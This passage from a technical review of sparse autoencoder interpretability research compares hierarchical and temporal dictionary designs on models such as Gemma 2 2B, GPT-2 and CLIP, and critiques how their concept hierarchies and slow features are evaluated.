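Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, recorded on Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than flat TopK SAEs with as many atoms as the H-SAEs had at the top level, and as well as a flat SAE that needed about four times as much computation. But an H-SAE with 16,000 parents and 16 children per parent has over 260,000 atoms, and it uses up to 64 coefficients per token where the flat SAE uses 32. Some of the improvement would probably come from the extra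 atoms and coefficients even if the children had no meaningful relation to their parents.

Absorption was lower in the H-SAE than in flat SAEs and grew more slowly with size. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight most active features on the last token of each version. On a scale where 0 means identical sets and 16 means no overlap, English and French differed by 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the flat SAE. The difference was smaller for the H-SAE in all six language pairs, by 1.3 to 1.8. A flat SAE may have separate atoms for a French full stop and an English one, and the H-SAE seems to need fewer such duplicates.

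Muchane and colleagues assess interpretability mainly through examples, because they consider automated scores misleading. One parent feature responds to marriage and has children for divorce, engagement and the word "marriage" itself. Another covers question words, with children for "what", "where" and "who". Such examples are easy to overrate, because a child can be active only where its parent is, so almost any division of the first parent's inputs would look like kinds of marriage. The children's recognisable meanings are more informative than their relation to the parent.

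The children add little computation because the SAE evaluates them only under active parents. With the settings used in the paper, the H-SAE even trained slightly faster than the flat SAE, which needed an additional procedure to keep its atoms in use. The main drawback is that each child can have only one parent. For example, one H-SAE put "Stanford" under "Bay Area". If the language model also represents Stanford as a university, the H-SAE needs a second copy of the feature under another parent.

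### Children that move to new parents

Tree SAE, the design of Cao and colleagues, has explicit links like an H-SAE but allows them to change. The designer divides the atoms into two or four levels and sets the number of active atoms in each. Every atom below the top level has a parent in some higher level, or else hangs directly from an imaginary root and can activate freely. Training combines three mechanisms:

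- A gate sets an atom's coefficient to zero unless its parent is active.
- As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of the first level, the first two levels, and so on.
- Every few thousand steps, the training program moves dead children, meaning those that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, to new parents.

The gate prevents a child atom from absorbing its parent, because silencing the parent would also silence the child. An atom elsewhere in the tree can still absorb the parent.

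To decide how many children each parent should have, the program sums the loss over all tokens where the parent is active. It then divides this total by the number of children the parent would have after receiving one more, and gives the next child to the parent with the highest result. Suppose two parents have totals of 12 and 5, and there are three children to assign. The first child goes to the parent with 12, since 12 is more than 5. The second goes to the same parent, since 12/2 = 6 is still more than 5. The third goes to the other parent, since 12/3 = 4 is less than 5.

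The tree is therefore partly learned, but the rule for moving children does not depend on meaning. It moves them to places where the reconstruction is poor and the parent is often active, and they then learn something useful there. Halfway through training, the program attaches all remaining dead atoms to the root, so part of the final dictionary may be flat.

On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues compared the designs with between 32 and 80 active atoms. They present most of the results as graphs:

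| Measure | Tree SAE compared with flat TopK | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | better | better |
| Absorption | lower | similar |
| Interpretability of atoms | similar or slightly better | similar |

Tree SAEs had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs in dictionaries of about 6,000 atoms, but the difference disappeared at 24,000. The better reconstruction is notable because the gate only restricts which codes are possible.

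The main drawback is dead atoms. In a test with four levels, moving children reduced the share of dead atoms to almost zero, while 8% of the third level stayed dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list a high number of dead atoms compared with other SAEs as a limitation. They attribute it to the rigid structure and suggest a softer gate.

### What makes one atom the parent of another

Researchers need a test to decide which pairs of atoms in a dictionary form a hierarchy. The usual one is activation coverage, the share of a child's active tokens on which the parent is active too:

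coverage = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where the child is active)

If the result is close to 1, the pair counts as parent and child. This test reflects how specific concepts fall under general ones, as every corgi is a dog. Cao and colleagues show that it also accepts unrelated pairs.

One example comes from a two-layer Tree SAE. An atom for time responds mainly to words such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. The coverage test gave it three children. Two respond to narrower cases of the same kind, one to "Monday". The third responds to "Republican" and "Democrat", and it passed because the time atom is weakly active on these words and the test counts any coefficient above zero. Very common atoms cause a similar problem. One atom with no recognisable meaning was active on 20% of all tokens and had perfect coverage of many specific atoms.

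Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the parent to help represent the child's concept. They train a linear probe to separate the tokens where the child is active from all others and take the probe's direction d* as the direction of the concept. The score of a pair is the smaller of two similarities:

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The pair scores high only if both atoms point partly along d*. For "short", d* might be (p + c)/√2, and the atoms p and c would each have a similarity of 0.71 to it. The time atom has a much lower similarity to the direction for "Republican" and "Democrat", so that pair scores low.

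The reconstruction condition also needs to be used together with coverage. For the "Monday" atom, an atom that responds to "Mon" and "Poly" as prefixes scored higher than the time atom, probably because "Monday" begins with "Mon". Only coverage identifies the time atom as the better parent. Coverage also detects absorption. If the "short" atom is (p + c)/√2 and the parent does not activate on "short", the score S is still 0.71, but coverage is zero.

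The reconstruction condition has some support outside Tree SAEs. In flat TopK dictionaries, whose training rewards neither coverage nor this condition, pairs with higher coverage tended to meet the condition more often.

### Scoring a tree by the rule that shaped it

Cao and colleagues used both conditions to compare the designs. For each SAE, they sampled 100 fairly common atoms as parents and looked for their children through coverage or, in the Tree SAE, through the tree's own links. A parent-child pair passed if both atoms were among the five in the dictionary most similar to the probe's direction. A much larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, and pairs found through the tree's own links passed slightly more often than those found through coverage.

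This is not a neutral comparison, because Tree SAEs train towards both conditions. The gate gives every linked pair perfect coverage. The loss favours the reconstruction condition, as the researchers' own analysis of a single parent and child explains. If c* is the child's concept, the loss for the pair is

‖αd_parent − c*‖² + ‖αd_parent + βd_child − c*‖²

where α and β are the coefficients. A flat SAE has only the second term, which the child can bring to zero alone while the parent points in an unrelated direction. The first term makes the parent represent part of the concept too. Cao and colleagues present this as an argument for the design, but it also means that a high score was likely whether or not GPT-2 organises its concepts as a tree.

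The choice of search method may also have helped Tree SAEs. The researchers tried four versions of the coverage search, picked the one that found the most valid pairs in Tree SAEs, and used it for every design. Another version might have worked better for the other designs.

Still, the outcome wasn't guaranteed. The analysis covers one parent with one child, while a real parent has to work with many children and also represent its own meaning, and some linked pairs in the trained Tree SAEs violate the reconstruction condition. Matryoshka SAEs train with the same kind of multi-level loss and scored lower, so the loss alone doesn't explain the result. The score is reasonable evidence that the gate and the loss work together as intended. The absorption and interpretability results are stronger evidence about GPT-2, because the objective doesn't directly reward either. On those measures, however,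 Tree SAEs were only about as good as Matryoshka SAEs, which have no links.

One could estimate how much of the score comes from the training objective by training a tree with random, fixed parent links and scoring it in the same way. If this tree scored nearly as well, the atoms would have adapted to whatever links they received. Cao and colleagues trained a Tree SAE without moving any children, but they used it only to count dead atoms.

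## Measuring whether learned hierarchies are meaningful

Cao and colleagues' score favours their own Tree SAE, so a fairer comparison needs criteria that don't come from any one design. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria largely from older research on taxonomies and applies them to six kinds of SAE.

They trained the SAEs on image encodings from CLIP, DINOv2 and Google's Gemma-4, with one vector per image. Each dictionary had about 6,100 atoms, and at most 64 were active per image during scoring. Four of the six designs were the flat TopK SAE, the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, MP-SAE and H-SAE. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides the atoms into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth, a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, reconstructs each activation from its 64 strongest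 atoms, then its 128 strongest, and so on up to all of them, and adds up the errors.

### What a hierarchy should satisfy

In Grandien and colleagues' running example, "tennis" is a parent and "tennis racket" is one of its children. They require seven things of such a hierarchy and give a measure for each:

- Each atom should stand for something coherent. The measure is the average similarity between the encodings of the images on which the atom is active, with more weight on strong activations.
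- Children should be more specific than their parents. The measure is the share of parent-child pairs in which the child has the higher coherence score.
- Siblings should be alike. For each child, the researchers average the encodings of its 20 strongest images, then compare these averages between siblings.
- An active child should imply an active parent. They count how often the parent is active when the child is.
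- A parent should usually be at least as strong as its child. They count how often its coefficient is larger when both are active.
- An active parent should often have an active child, since most pictures of tennis show some particular aspect of it.
- The strengths of parent and child should rise together. The measure is the rank correlation between the parent's coefficient and that of its strongest child.

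None of these measures needs labels, but Grandien and colleagues checked some of them on the ImageNet class hierarchy, where the right answer is known. The child class had the higher coherence score in 94% of parent-child pairs. This is reassuring, but ImageNet is an easy case. Every class is clean, and a general class is bound to be varied because it contains the images of its subclasses.

A learned atom can also respond to varied images because it is noisy. It then gets a low coherence score, just like an atom for a broad concept. A noisy parent with a coherent child therefore counts as a correct pair, and a coherent parent with a noisy child counts as a wrong one.

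### Links from co-activation

Most of these SAEs contain no explicit links, so Grandien and colleagues had to find them post hoc. They used a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, which gives each pair of atoms the score

score = (child's total activation on images where both are active) / (child's total activation on all images)

If a child has coefficients of 5, 4 and 1 on three images and the parent is active on the first two, the score is 9/10. Counting the images without weighting them would give 2/3. Grandien and colleagues drew a link wherever the score reached 0.9. They then removed very small groups, atoms with hundreds of children, and any link that a longer chain of links already implied. An atom may have several parents in the resulting graph.

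The weighting discounts weak child activations but not weak parent activations. So the time atom that Cao and colleagues found weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat" could still count as a parent under this rule.

Encoding each image as a single vector is another source of false links. Wittenmayer and colleagues had applied the method to small patches to avoid linking concepts such as "cow" and "field" just because cows often stand in fields. Grandien and colleagues found such links. For example, one parent responded to birds against an open sky, and its children included moons and plants.

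The rule also largely guarantees that an active child implies an active parent, so we learn little about these graphs from a high score on that requirement. It excludes pairs with severe absorption, because the parent is inactive when the absorbing atom is active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example in which the atom for words beginning with "s" failed to activate on 682 test tokens where a more specific atom for "st" was active instead. It concludes that absorbing atoms are overlapping concepts, not children of the atoms they replace. That conclusion depends on defining a child by co-activation, since by spelling, "st" words are a subset of "s" words.

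### Six SAEs on the same images

The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the number of links divided by the number of atoms that have a parent.

| SAE | Atoms in the graph | Atoms below the second level | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK (flat) | 2,120 | 80 | 1.5 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 1.8 |
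| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,147 | 2.1 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 | 1 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | – | – |

The flat SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its atoms belonged to the graph, children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings resembled each other. Since TopK training does not encourage links between atoms, this is fairly good evidence that CLIP's encodings contain general and specific features. The linking method may have helped a little, because it tends to choose frequently active atoms as parents, and these may have more varied images. But the Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes scored near chance on specificity under the same procedure, so the procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. For the other two encoders, the flat SAE's graph was smaller, with about 14% of the atoms.

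The flat SAE's weakness was in how parent and child atoms activated together. Parents often activated more weakly than their children, the strengths of the two activations were poorly correlated, and many active parents had no active child. EWG-SAE was no better. Both Matryoshka designs did better on these measures overall, and the one with nested sparsity generally did best.

Nested sparsity was also the only design to produce a substantial hierarchy of more than two levels, but some of that depth is doubtful. Specificity increased from the first level to the second and then stayed about the same. About 1,700 atoms had a sibling that was active alongside them on more than half of the images where either was active, so part of the graph may consist of near-duplicates stacked above one another.

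Dictionary size may also limit the depth of the hierarchy. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in a flat SAE with 131,072 atoms, trained on text embeddings. Some of these pairs form three-level chains, such as music, jazz and John Coltrane, which shows that a flat dictionary can contain more than two levels. They did not score how many of the pairs make sense.

MP-SAE produced no graph for CLIP, probably because its step-by-step encoder rarely activates similar atoms together. With a different measure of similarity, Grandien and colleagues built a graph of about 500 atoms, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of pairs. The main differences among the other designs stayed the same under that measure.

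### H-SAE and its incoherent children

H-SAE's parents and children were active together, as its architecture requires. But its atoms were about as coherent as random sets of images, and its children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent responded to scenes of the environment and pollution, and another to kitchens and living rooms. Their children had no clear connection to these themes, and the images that most strongly activated some of them had nothing recognisable in common. Grandien and colleagues attribute this more to the poor quality of the child atoms than to a failure of hierarchy.

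Reconstruction error did not reveal the meaningless links in H-SAE, which explained 88.6% of the variance on CLIP, compared with 89.0% for the flat SAE. An imposed tree can thus satisfy its own activation rule and reconstruct well even when its links are meaningless.

The result may not apply to H-SAEs in general. Grandien and colleagues used 361 parents so that the total number of atoms would match the other designs, whereas Muchane and colleagues used 16,000 on a language model. With 32 parents active per image, the average parent was active on 9% of all images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in the larger dictionary. It is hard to assign a single meaning to parents that broad, and each has only 16 children to divide its images among. A fairer test would use many more parents.

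### Soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form of absorption in addition to the usual hard form. In soft absorption, the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. The average correlation between parent and child strengths was positive for every SAE with a graph, but in each of these SAEs the correlation was negative for many parents.

For example, let p and c be perpendicular directions, with p representing "tennis" and c representing what distinguishes a racket. One dictionary has the atoms p and c. The other has the parent atom p and a child atom, 0.6p + 0.8c, that leans towards it.

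| Activation | Code with atoms p and c | Code with atoms p and 0.6p + 0.8c |
|---|---|---|
| 5p + 2c | (5, 2) | (3.5, 2.5) |
| 5p + 4c | (5, 4) | (2, 5) |

Both activations contain the same amount of "tennis", but in the second dictionary the parent's coefficient falls from 3.5 to 2 as the racket becomes more prominent. With about 6.7 units of c, the coefficient would reach zero, which would be hard absorption.

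Both dictionaries reconstruct these activations perfectly with two atoms, so TopK training does not favor the first. The L1 penalty is lower for the second, with a total of 7 instead of 9 for the stronger racket. This could explain why soft absorption persists in designs that reduce hard absorption.

The correlation is also hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues point out that when a child never occurs without its parent, one can move part of the parent's direction from one atom to the other without changing when either is active. Their theorem for hierarchies therefore guarantees only that a large enough dictionary recovers *when* fairly common parents and children are active, not how strongly. A negative correlation may reflect how the dictionary divides a shared direction, so it is weak evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy. The correlation still matters to anyone who reads an atom's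 strength as the amount of evidence for a concept.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, use the same freedom to correct a trained SAE. After finding each atom's parents, they move the part of the atom's direction that lines up with its parents back to the parents. One such update lowered the absorption rate for first letters from 42% to 28% and left the reconstruction almost unchanged.

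### Pools, ponds and billiard tables

One hierarchy learned from CLIP has a general atom for "pool", with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look different, but CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and captions for both use the word "pool". In a similar case, angels were grouped with birds, probably because of their wings.

A person judging the "pool" group as a taxonomy would call it a mistake, but it could well be a correct description of CLIP, because the SAE received no words and must have found the connection in CLIP's encodings. Making a hierarchy look sensible to people is therefore a different goal from making it faithful to the network.

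Grandien and colleagues' measures don't fully separate the two. The measures compute similarity from image encodings, not human judgments, so a group containing both kinds of pool can score well if CLIP encodes them similarly. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend human inspection alongside the scores.

### A comparison on a language model

All of these results, including those for Gemma-4, concern images. Shen and colleagues made a comparable test on text, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Their paper mainly introduces AG-SAE, which repeatedly works out a set of parents for each atom during training and then adjusts the dictionary to fit. An atom can have zero, one, or several parents. They compared AG-SAE with a flat SAE linked post hoc, a Matryoshka SAE, a Tree SAE, and Luo and colleagues' HSAE, which is different from Muchane and colleagues' H-SAE.

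The table gives the share of single-parent links that passed each test. An AI model judged whether each relation made sense, without being told which SAE it came from.

| SAE | Link holds on new text | Child adds to the reconstruction | Relation makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% |
| Flat, linked post hoc | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| HSAE | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% |
| Matryoshka, several parents allowed | 60.4% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
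| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

AG-SAE beats the flat SAE by 28 points on links that hold on new text, but by only 8 points on relations that the judge said make sense. The judge's assessment is more independent evidence than the other two tests, because AG-SAE selects parents by criteria much like the ones those tests use. The flat SAE scored higher with the judge than all three older structured designs, which agrees with Grandien and colleagues' finding that a flat dictionary already contains much of the hierarchy.

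The scores reflect both the dictionary and the method used to link its atoms, so they don't show that Matryoshka or Tree SAEs have worse atoms. Shen and colleagues linked the flat SAE's atoms with a thorough search like the one in AG-SAE, but used a simpler similarity measure for the Matryoshka SAE and the built-in links for the Tree SAE.

Testing whether a child improves the reconstruction is a useful addition to Grandien and colleagues' list. A near-copy of a parent can co-activate perfectly and look very similar to its siblings, but adding it to the parents hardly reduces the reconstruction error.

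### A prediction about families of concepts

Measures of co-activation describe the hierarchy in a finished dictionary. Zhang and colleagues' method, HiPACE, starts with a prediction of when a family of concepts will share one parent atom instead of having an atom for each child. For example, apple, banana and pear could share a single fruit atom. They call this sharing absorption.

In their model, each child has the direction v + αrᵢ. All the children share v, while the r's are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k children are active at once, the activation is

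x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active atoms. There are two simple ways to represent x:

1. An atom for each child reconstructs x exactly with k active atoms, at a total cost of λk.
2. A single atom for v misses all the differences between the children, at a total cost of α²k + λ.

The shared atom gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). With α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five, so families whose members often occur together merge at a lower λ.

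In 30 simulated settings, the formula predicted the changeover to within about 5%. That check compared the same two strategies as the formula, so it mainly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on simulated data are a better test, and they changed over within one step of the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept both a parent atom and child-specific atoms.

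The first test on a real model failed. Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to a measure based on how often the same atom was the most active one across a whole family. They predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower with the estimated boundary but found +0.41, and the measure depended heavily on family size. They then developed a second measure using 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database that links general and specific words. The second measure compares how well the dictionary's atoms match the family's shared direction with how well they match the directions of the individual children. A lower boundary should go with a better match to the shared direction, so the predicted correlation is again negative.

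They then fixed the procedure and tested it on new families in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The correlations, adjusted for family size, were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Using new families guards against choosing a measure that fits only the original ones. But they had picked a different way of computing the shared direction for each of these layers, and they have not repeated the successful test on another model.

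For a null model, Zhang and colleagues replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 shuffled groupings gave correlations as strong as the real ones, so the result depends on which words are grouped together, not just on group size. Grandien and colleagues' random baselines don't test this, because they never reassign children to other parents. The shuffled families may still differ from real ones in word frequency or spelling, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling the families also leaves the dictionary unchanged, so this control can't separate what SAE training contributed from what was already in the activations.

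Finally, Zhang and colleagues intervened in layer 6. Adding a family's parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent word by a median of 0.052 logits, or about 5% in odds. Reversing the direction lowered it by 0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. These results show that the directions influence the model's output, which co-activation alone could not show. But adding a child direction also raised the preference for the parent word by 0.052, so the experiment shows that the family's shared subspace matters, but not that the model treats one direction as the parent of another. Zhang and colleagues say a finer test would first make the parent and child directions perpendicular, so that each could be changed without changing the other.

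## Dictionaries that favour slow change across tokens

Groups, grids and trees relate the atoms that describe a single activation. But language models process tokens in order, and the topic of a text usually stays the same for many words. Some researchers have trained dictionaries in which certain atoms change slowly from token to token. They hope the slow atoms will capture topic and meaning, while the others capture spelling and grammar.

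### Penalties on change

One way to favour slow change is to penalise a coefficient's total variation, the sum of its absolute changes between neighbouring steps:

TV(z) = |z₂ − z₁| + |z₃ − z₂| + … + |z_T − z_{T−1}|

Suppose one atom has the coefficients (0, 0, 5, 5, 0) on five tokens and another has (0, 5, 0, 5, 0). Both have an L1 norm of 10. The first changes by 5 twice, so its total variation is 10, while the second changes by 5 four times, giving 20.

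Some designers square the changes in activation between tokens instead of taking their absolute values. A jump from 0 to 5 then adds 25 to the penalty, while five steps of 1 add only 5, so the squared version favours gradual drift. Total variation, the sum of the absolute changes, is 5 in both cases, so it suits a feature that switches on at the start of a passage and stays on.

Neither version penalises a coefficient that never changes, which favours a constant code. Dieleman, Nash and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with speech in *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*. Their autoencoder turns audio into four channels that should change rarely, so that each channel compresses to a short list of values and durations. Under the total variation penalty, some channels typically collapsed to zero and the reconstructions got worse.

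Dieleman and colleagues fixed this with a group-sparse penalty, the square of a group lasso in which each block holds the changes in all four channels at one step. As they note, this encourages the channels to change together, so synchronised changes in the result are weak evidence about speech. They also adjusted the penalty during training to reach about 75 changes per second, so the audio determined where the changes fell but not their overall rate.

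### The independence assumption

*Priors in Time* argues that ordinary SAEs make the wrong assumptions about language. Their sparsity penalties and limits are sums with one term per token. If we read such a sum as a negative log probability, the probability is a product with one factor per token, so the codes at different tokens are independent. Every factor also has the same form, so the number of active atoms should follow the same distribution at the start of a text as at token 500. The argument covers ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

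In Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated number of dimensions that activations occupy grew with position in the text, and the growth disappeared when researchers randomly permuted the positions. The 500 preceding activations could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. If the variance were spread evenly, 500 random directions in a space as wide as Gemma's would capture about 22% of it.

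This shows a mismatch between the prior and the activations, but an SAE can still learn codes that depart from the prior. Its encoder reads activations that already contain the context, and it can use the same atom on a hundred tokens in a row without extra penalty, though the objective doesn't reward it for doing so. A tight sparsity limit is more restrictive. A fixed set of k atoms spans at most k dimensions, so if the activations near some point vary in more than k dimensions, an accurate SAE must use different atoms for neighbouring activations.

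In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured continuity across tokens in flat dictionaries. They recorded the activation's component along an atom's direction when the atom was active and again some tokens later. If the component averages 1 over all tokens, 5 when the atom is active, and 2 after sixteen more tokens, the persistence at that distance is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

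As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes any lasting topic. In their fitted curves, about 26% of the persistence measured at one token remains after 64 tokens in real documents, compared with 2 to 3% in the control. Since the training of these SAEs didn't reward continuity, this is good evidence that the continuity is present in the model's activations.

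They also tested whether an atom's earlier coefficients could improve the reconstruction of later activations. Coefficients from one token earlier removed 0.4 to 0.9% of the remaining error, while coefficients from shuffled text removed none. So earlier coefficients contain some information that flat SAEs miss, but at least in this simple test, it accounts for very little of the error.

### A predictable part and a new part

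*Priors in Time* proposes Temporal Feature Analysis, which gives the context its own part of the code:

x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, p_t is the part of the code that context predicts, and n_t is the new part. The method computes them in three steps:

1. An attention module compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their codes, which gives p_t.
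2. The method subtracts Dp_t from the activation.
3. An SAE encodes the remainder as n_t, with a limit on the number of active atoms.

For example, if the earlier tokens and the current one all contain 3 units of "courtroom", and the current one also contains 2 units of "plural noun", the predicted part should hold "courtroom" and the new part should hold "plural noun". The current activation helps to choose which earlier tokens count, so the predicted part isn't a pure forecast. The method applies sparsity only to the new part, which it still assumes is independent across tokens.

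After training on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method explained as much variance as a BatchTopK SAE (79% on web text). The predicted part made up about 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 17% of the variance alone, so it seems to contain mostly information that changes little across tokens.

The researchers then compared the predicted codes with flat SAE codes in several settings:

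- GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with abrupt changes of event and labelled the events. Predicted codes were much more alike within an event than across events, whereas SAE codes showed little similarity between tokens in either case.
- In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although readers first take it for a noun. Clustering the predicted codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while SAE codes followed the misleading one.
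- In 1,000 chat conversations, the predicted codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and traced a smooth path through each conversation. The paths of SAE codes were jagged.
- The model read a random walk of 500 tokens over a 3 × 3 grid of unrelated words, and gradually learned which words were neighbours. A plot of the predicted codes recovered the grid much more clearly than a plot of SAE codes.

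We would expect smooth paths from this design, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their earlier tokens, so their averages will be similar if the attention weights are similar. The event boundaries are more informative, because a simple running average would blur a sudden change instead of marking it. However, the researchers compared the predicted codes with the unaveraged codes of flat SAEs, so we can't tell how much a running average would have achieved.

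They also measured the similarity between subject and verb in 50 misleading, ambiguous sentences and 50 clear versions. The similarity was nearly the same in both versions for predicted codes, but varied for SAE codes. They took this as a sign that the predicted codes retain both readings. But a code that averages over earlier words would probably be stable in this test even if it encoded no grammatical information.

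As an intervention in the grid experiment, the researchers replaced the last token's position in the plotted grid with another word's and checked whether the model then predicted that word's neighbours. With predicted codes, this worked for four of the nine words, compared with essentially none with SAE codes. For two of those four words, it also worked with the new part, so the slow code wasn't always necessary. Four in nine is a modest success rate, but smoothness alone can't explain it, because the training objective didn't include the model's predictions.

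### Comparing neighbouring tokens

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary encoder and changes the loss. It assigns 20% of the atoms to a high-level group and the rest to a low-level group. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group must reconstruct the activation on its own, and the two groups must also reconstruct it together.

A contrastive loss applies only to the high-level group. Training loads each token together with the token before it and mixes pairs from many texts in a batch. If s(i, j) is the cosine similarity between the high-level code of a token in pair i and that of the earlier token in pair j, the loss for pair i is

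−log( exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) )

plus a matching term with the roles reversed. The loss is low when a token's code resembles its own predecessor's more than it resembles the others'. In a batch of two pairs, similarities of 0.9 with the right predecessor and 0.1 with the wrong one give about 0.37. A code that never changes has a similarity of 1 with both and gives 0.69, so a constant code no longer wins.

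Besides smoothness, this loss rewards encoding information that distinguishes texts, such as topic, because the high-level code has to match each token with its predecessor. We should therefore expect the high-level atoms to be good indicators of which text a token came from.

Bhalla and colleagues checked what the atoms contain by training classifiers to predict a token's subject, source question and part of speech from its code. The tokens came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Temporal SAEs clearly beat flat and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, and were no worse, or only slightly worse, on part of speech. The question result is close to what the loss rewards. The subject result goes somewhat further, because the codes must share something across different questions on the same subject, and training used no subject labels.

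The separation between the groups was incomplete. The high-level atoms held more information about subjects and questions, but the two groups held roughly equal information about parts of speech. The balance also depended on design choices. When the researchers paired each token with a random recent token instead of the one just before it, accuracy rose by 11 points for questions and fell by 10 for parts of speech. When they replaced the contrastive loss with a penalty on squared changes, accuracy fell by 7 points for subjects and 10 for questions.

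Temporal SAEs performed only slightly worse than other SAEs, if at all, in most tests. On Gemma 2 2B, they explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a flat SAE, and their atoms were equally easy to describe. On the smaller Pythia-160m, descriptions were slightly less accurate (0.81 against 0.85). Absorption was about the same as for Matryoshka SAEs. Training needs more memory because each token is paired with the one before it.

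The researchers measured smoothness by an atom's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Gemma, the high-level atoms scored 0.10 and the low-level atoms 0.15, where lower is smoother. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as the flat SAE. The loss seems to have sorted atoms by speed without making the dictionary smoother overall.

The test text for topic changes consisted of a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, joined together. The Temporal SAE's most active atoms mostly switched at the boundaries between texts, while many of the most active atoms in the other SAEs were noisy or stayed active throughout. A few of the Temporal SAE's atoms stayed active in later, unrelated texts. The encoder processes each token independently, so this carry-over must come from the language model's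 activations.

Steering is a better test of whether the model uses these directions. The researchers increased about 30 atoms, one at a time, while Gemma wrote text, and another model graded whether the concept appeared and whether the text was coherent. Temporal SAEs gave a better trade-off between the two than two Matryoshka SAEs did. At high strength, an atom for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the closest Matryoshka atom produced a string of digits.

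The loss did not involve generated text, so training did not directly reward the steering result. But steering raises an atom on every token, which is the pattern high-level atoms learned. The concepts also didn't match exactly across the SAEs. If the published atom numbers follow the order in the paper's formulas, about a quarter of the steered atoms belonged to the low-level group, so slowness may not explain the whole advantage.

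In one practical use, the researchers compared how active atoms were on responses that people had chosen or rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. Atoms for formal language and quotations were more active in the rejected responses. This made little sense until the researchers looked at length and found that rejected responses averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

### A learned timescale for each atom

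Temporal SAEs fix in advance which atoms should be slow. Luo and colleagues let training decide. In their Persistent SAE, a BatchTopK encoder computes a sparse coefficient a_t for each atom, and the atom also keeps a state h_t:

h_t = λh_{t−1} + (1 − λ)a_t

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training adjusts a separate λ for each atom, between 0 and 0.999. If an atom has a coefficient of 10 on one token and zero afterwards, its state is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on when λ is 0.9, and 9, 0.9, 0.09 and so on when λ is 0.1. The loss does not reward smoothness, so λ should rise only where keeping more of the previous state helps the reconstruction.

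Most atoms were fast, with a median λ of about 0.14 on Pythia-160m whether λ started training at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Activations also persisted longer along the directions of atoms with a larger λ, by the same measure used earlier for flat SAEs. The high-level and low-level groups of a Temporal SAE showed no clear difference on this measure. Across ten language models, λ tended to be larger in larger models, with a median of 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

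These learned timescales are better evidence than smoothness in a dictionary trained to be smooth, but they could have another cause. The limit on active atoms applies to new coefficients, not to states, so remembering an atom is a way around it. On Gemma, about 23 atoms received a new coefficient at each token, while about 560 had a nonzero state. Most of these states contributed little, though, since the SAE explained 71.8% of the variance with only the 40 largest and 72.5% with all of them.

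The timescales are also short. Among the published examples for Gemma, the slowest atom responds to cosmology and has a λ of 0.918. Its state halves in about eight tokens and falls to 1.4% of its initial value after 50. Training on sequences of 32 tokens gave nearly the same distribution of λ as training on 512, so most of the values probably reflect continuity over a few words, not over a whole document.

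Luo and colleagues compared the designs on Gemma 2 2B, giving each one 16,384 atoms and about 500 million training tokens. Smoothness is the largest-jump measure from the previous comparison, so lower values are smoother.

| Measure | Flat (BatchTopK) | Temporal SAE | Temporal Feature Analysis | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 73% | 70% | 62% | 73% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
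| Smoothness of the slow atoms | – | 0.10 | – | 0.03 |
| Trainable parameters (millions) | 75.5 | 75.5 | 1,111.6 | 75.5 |

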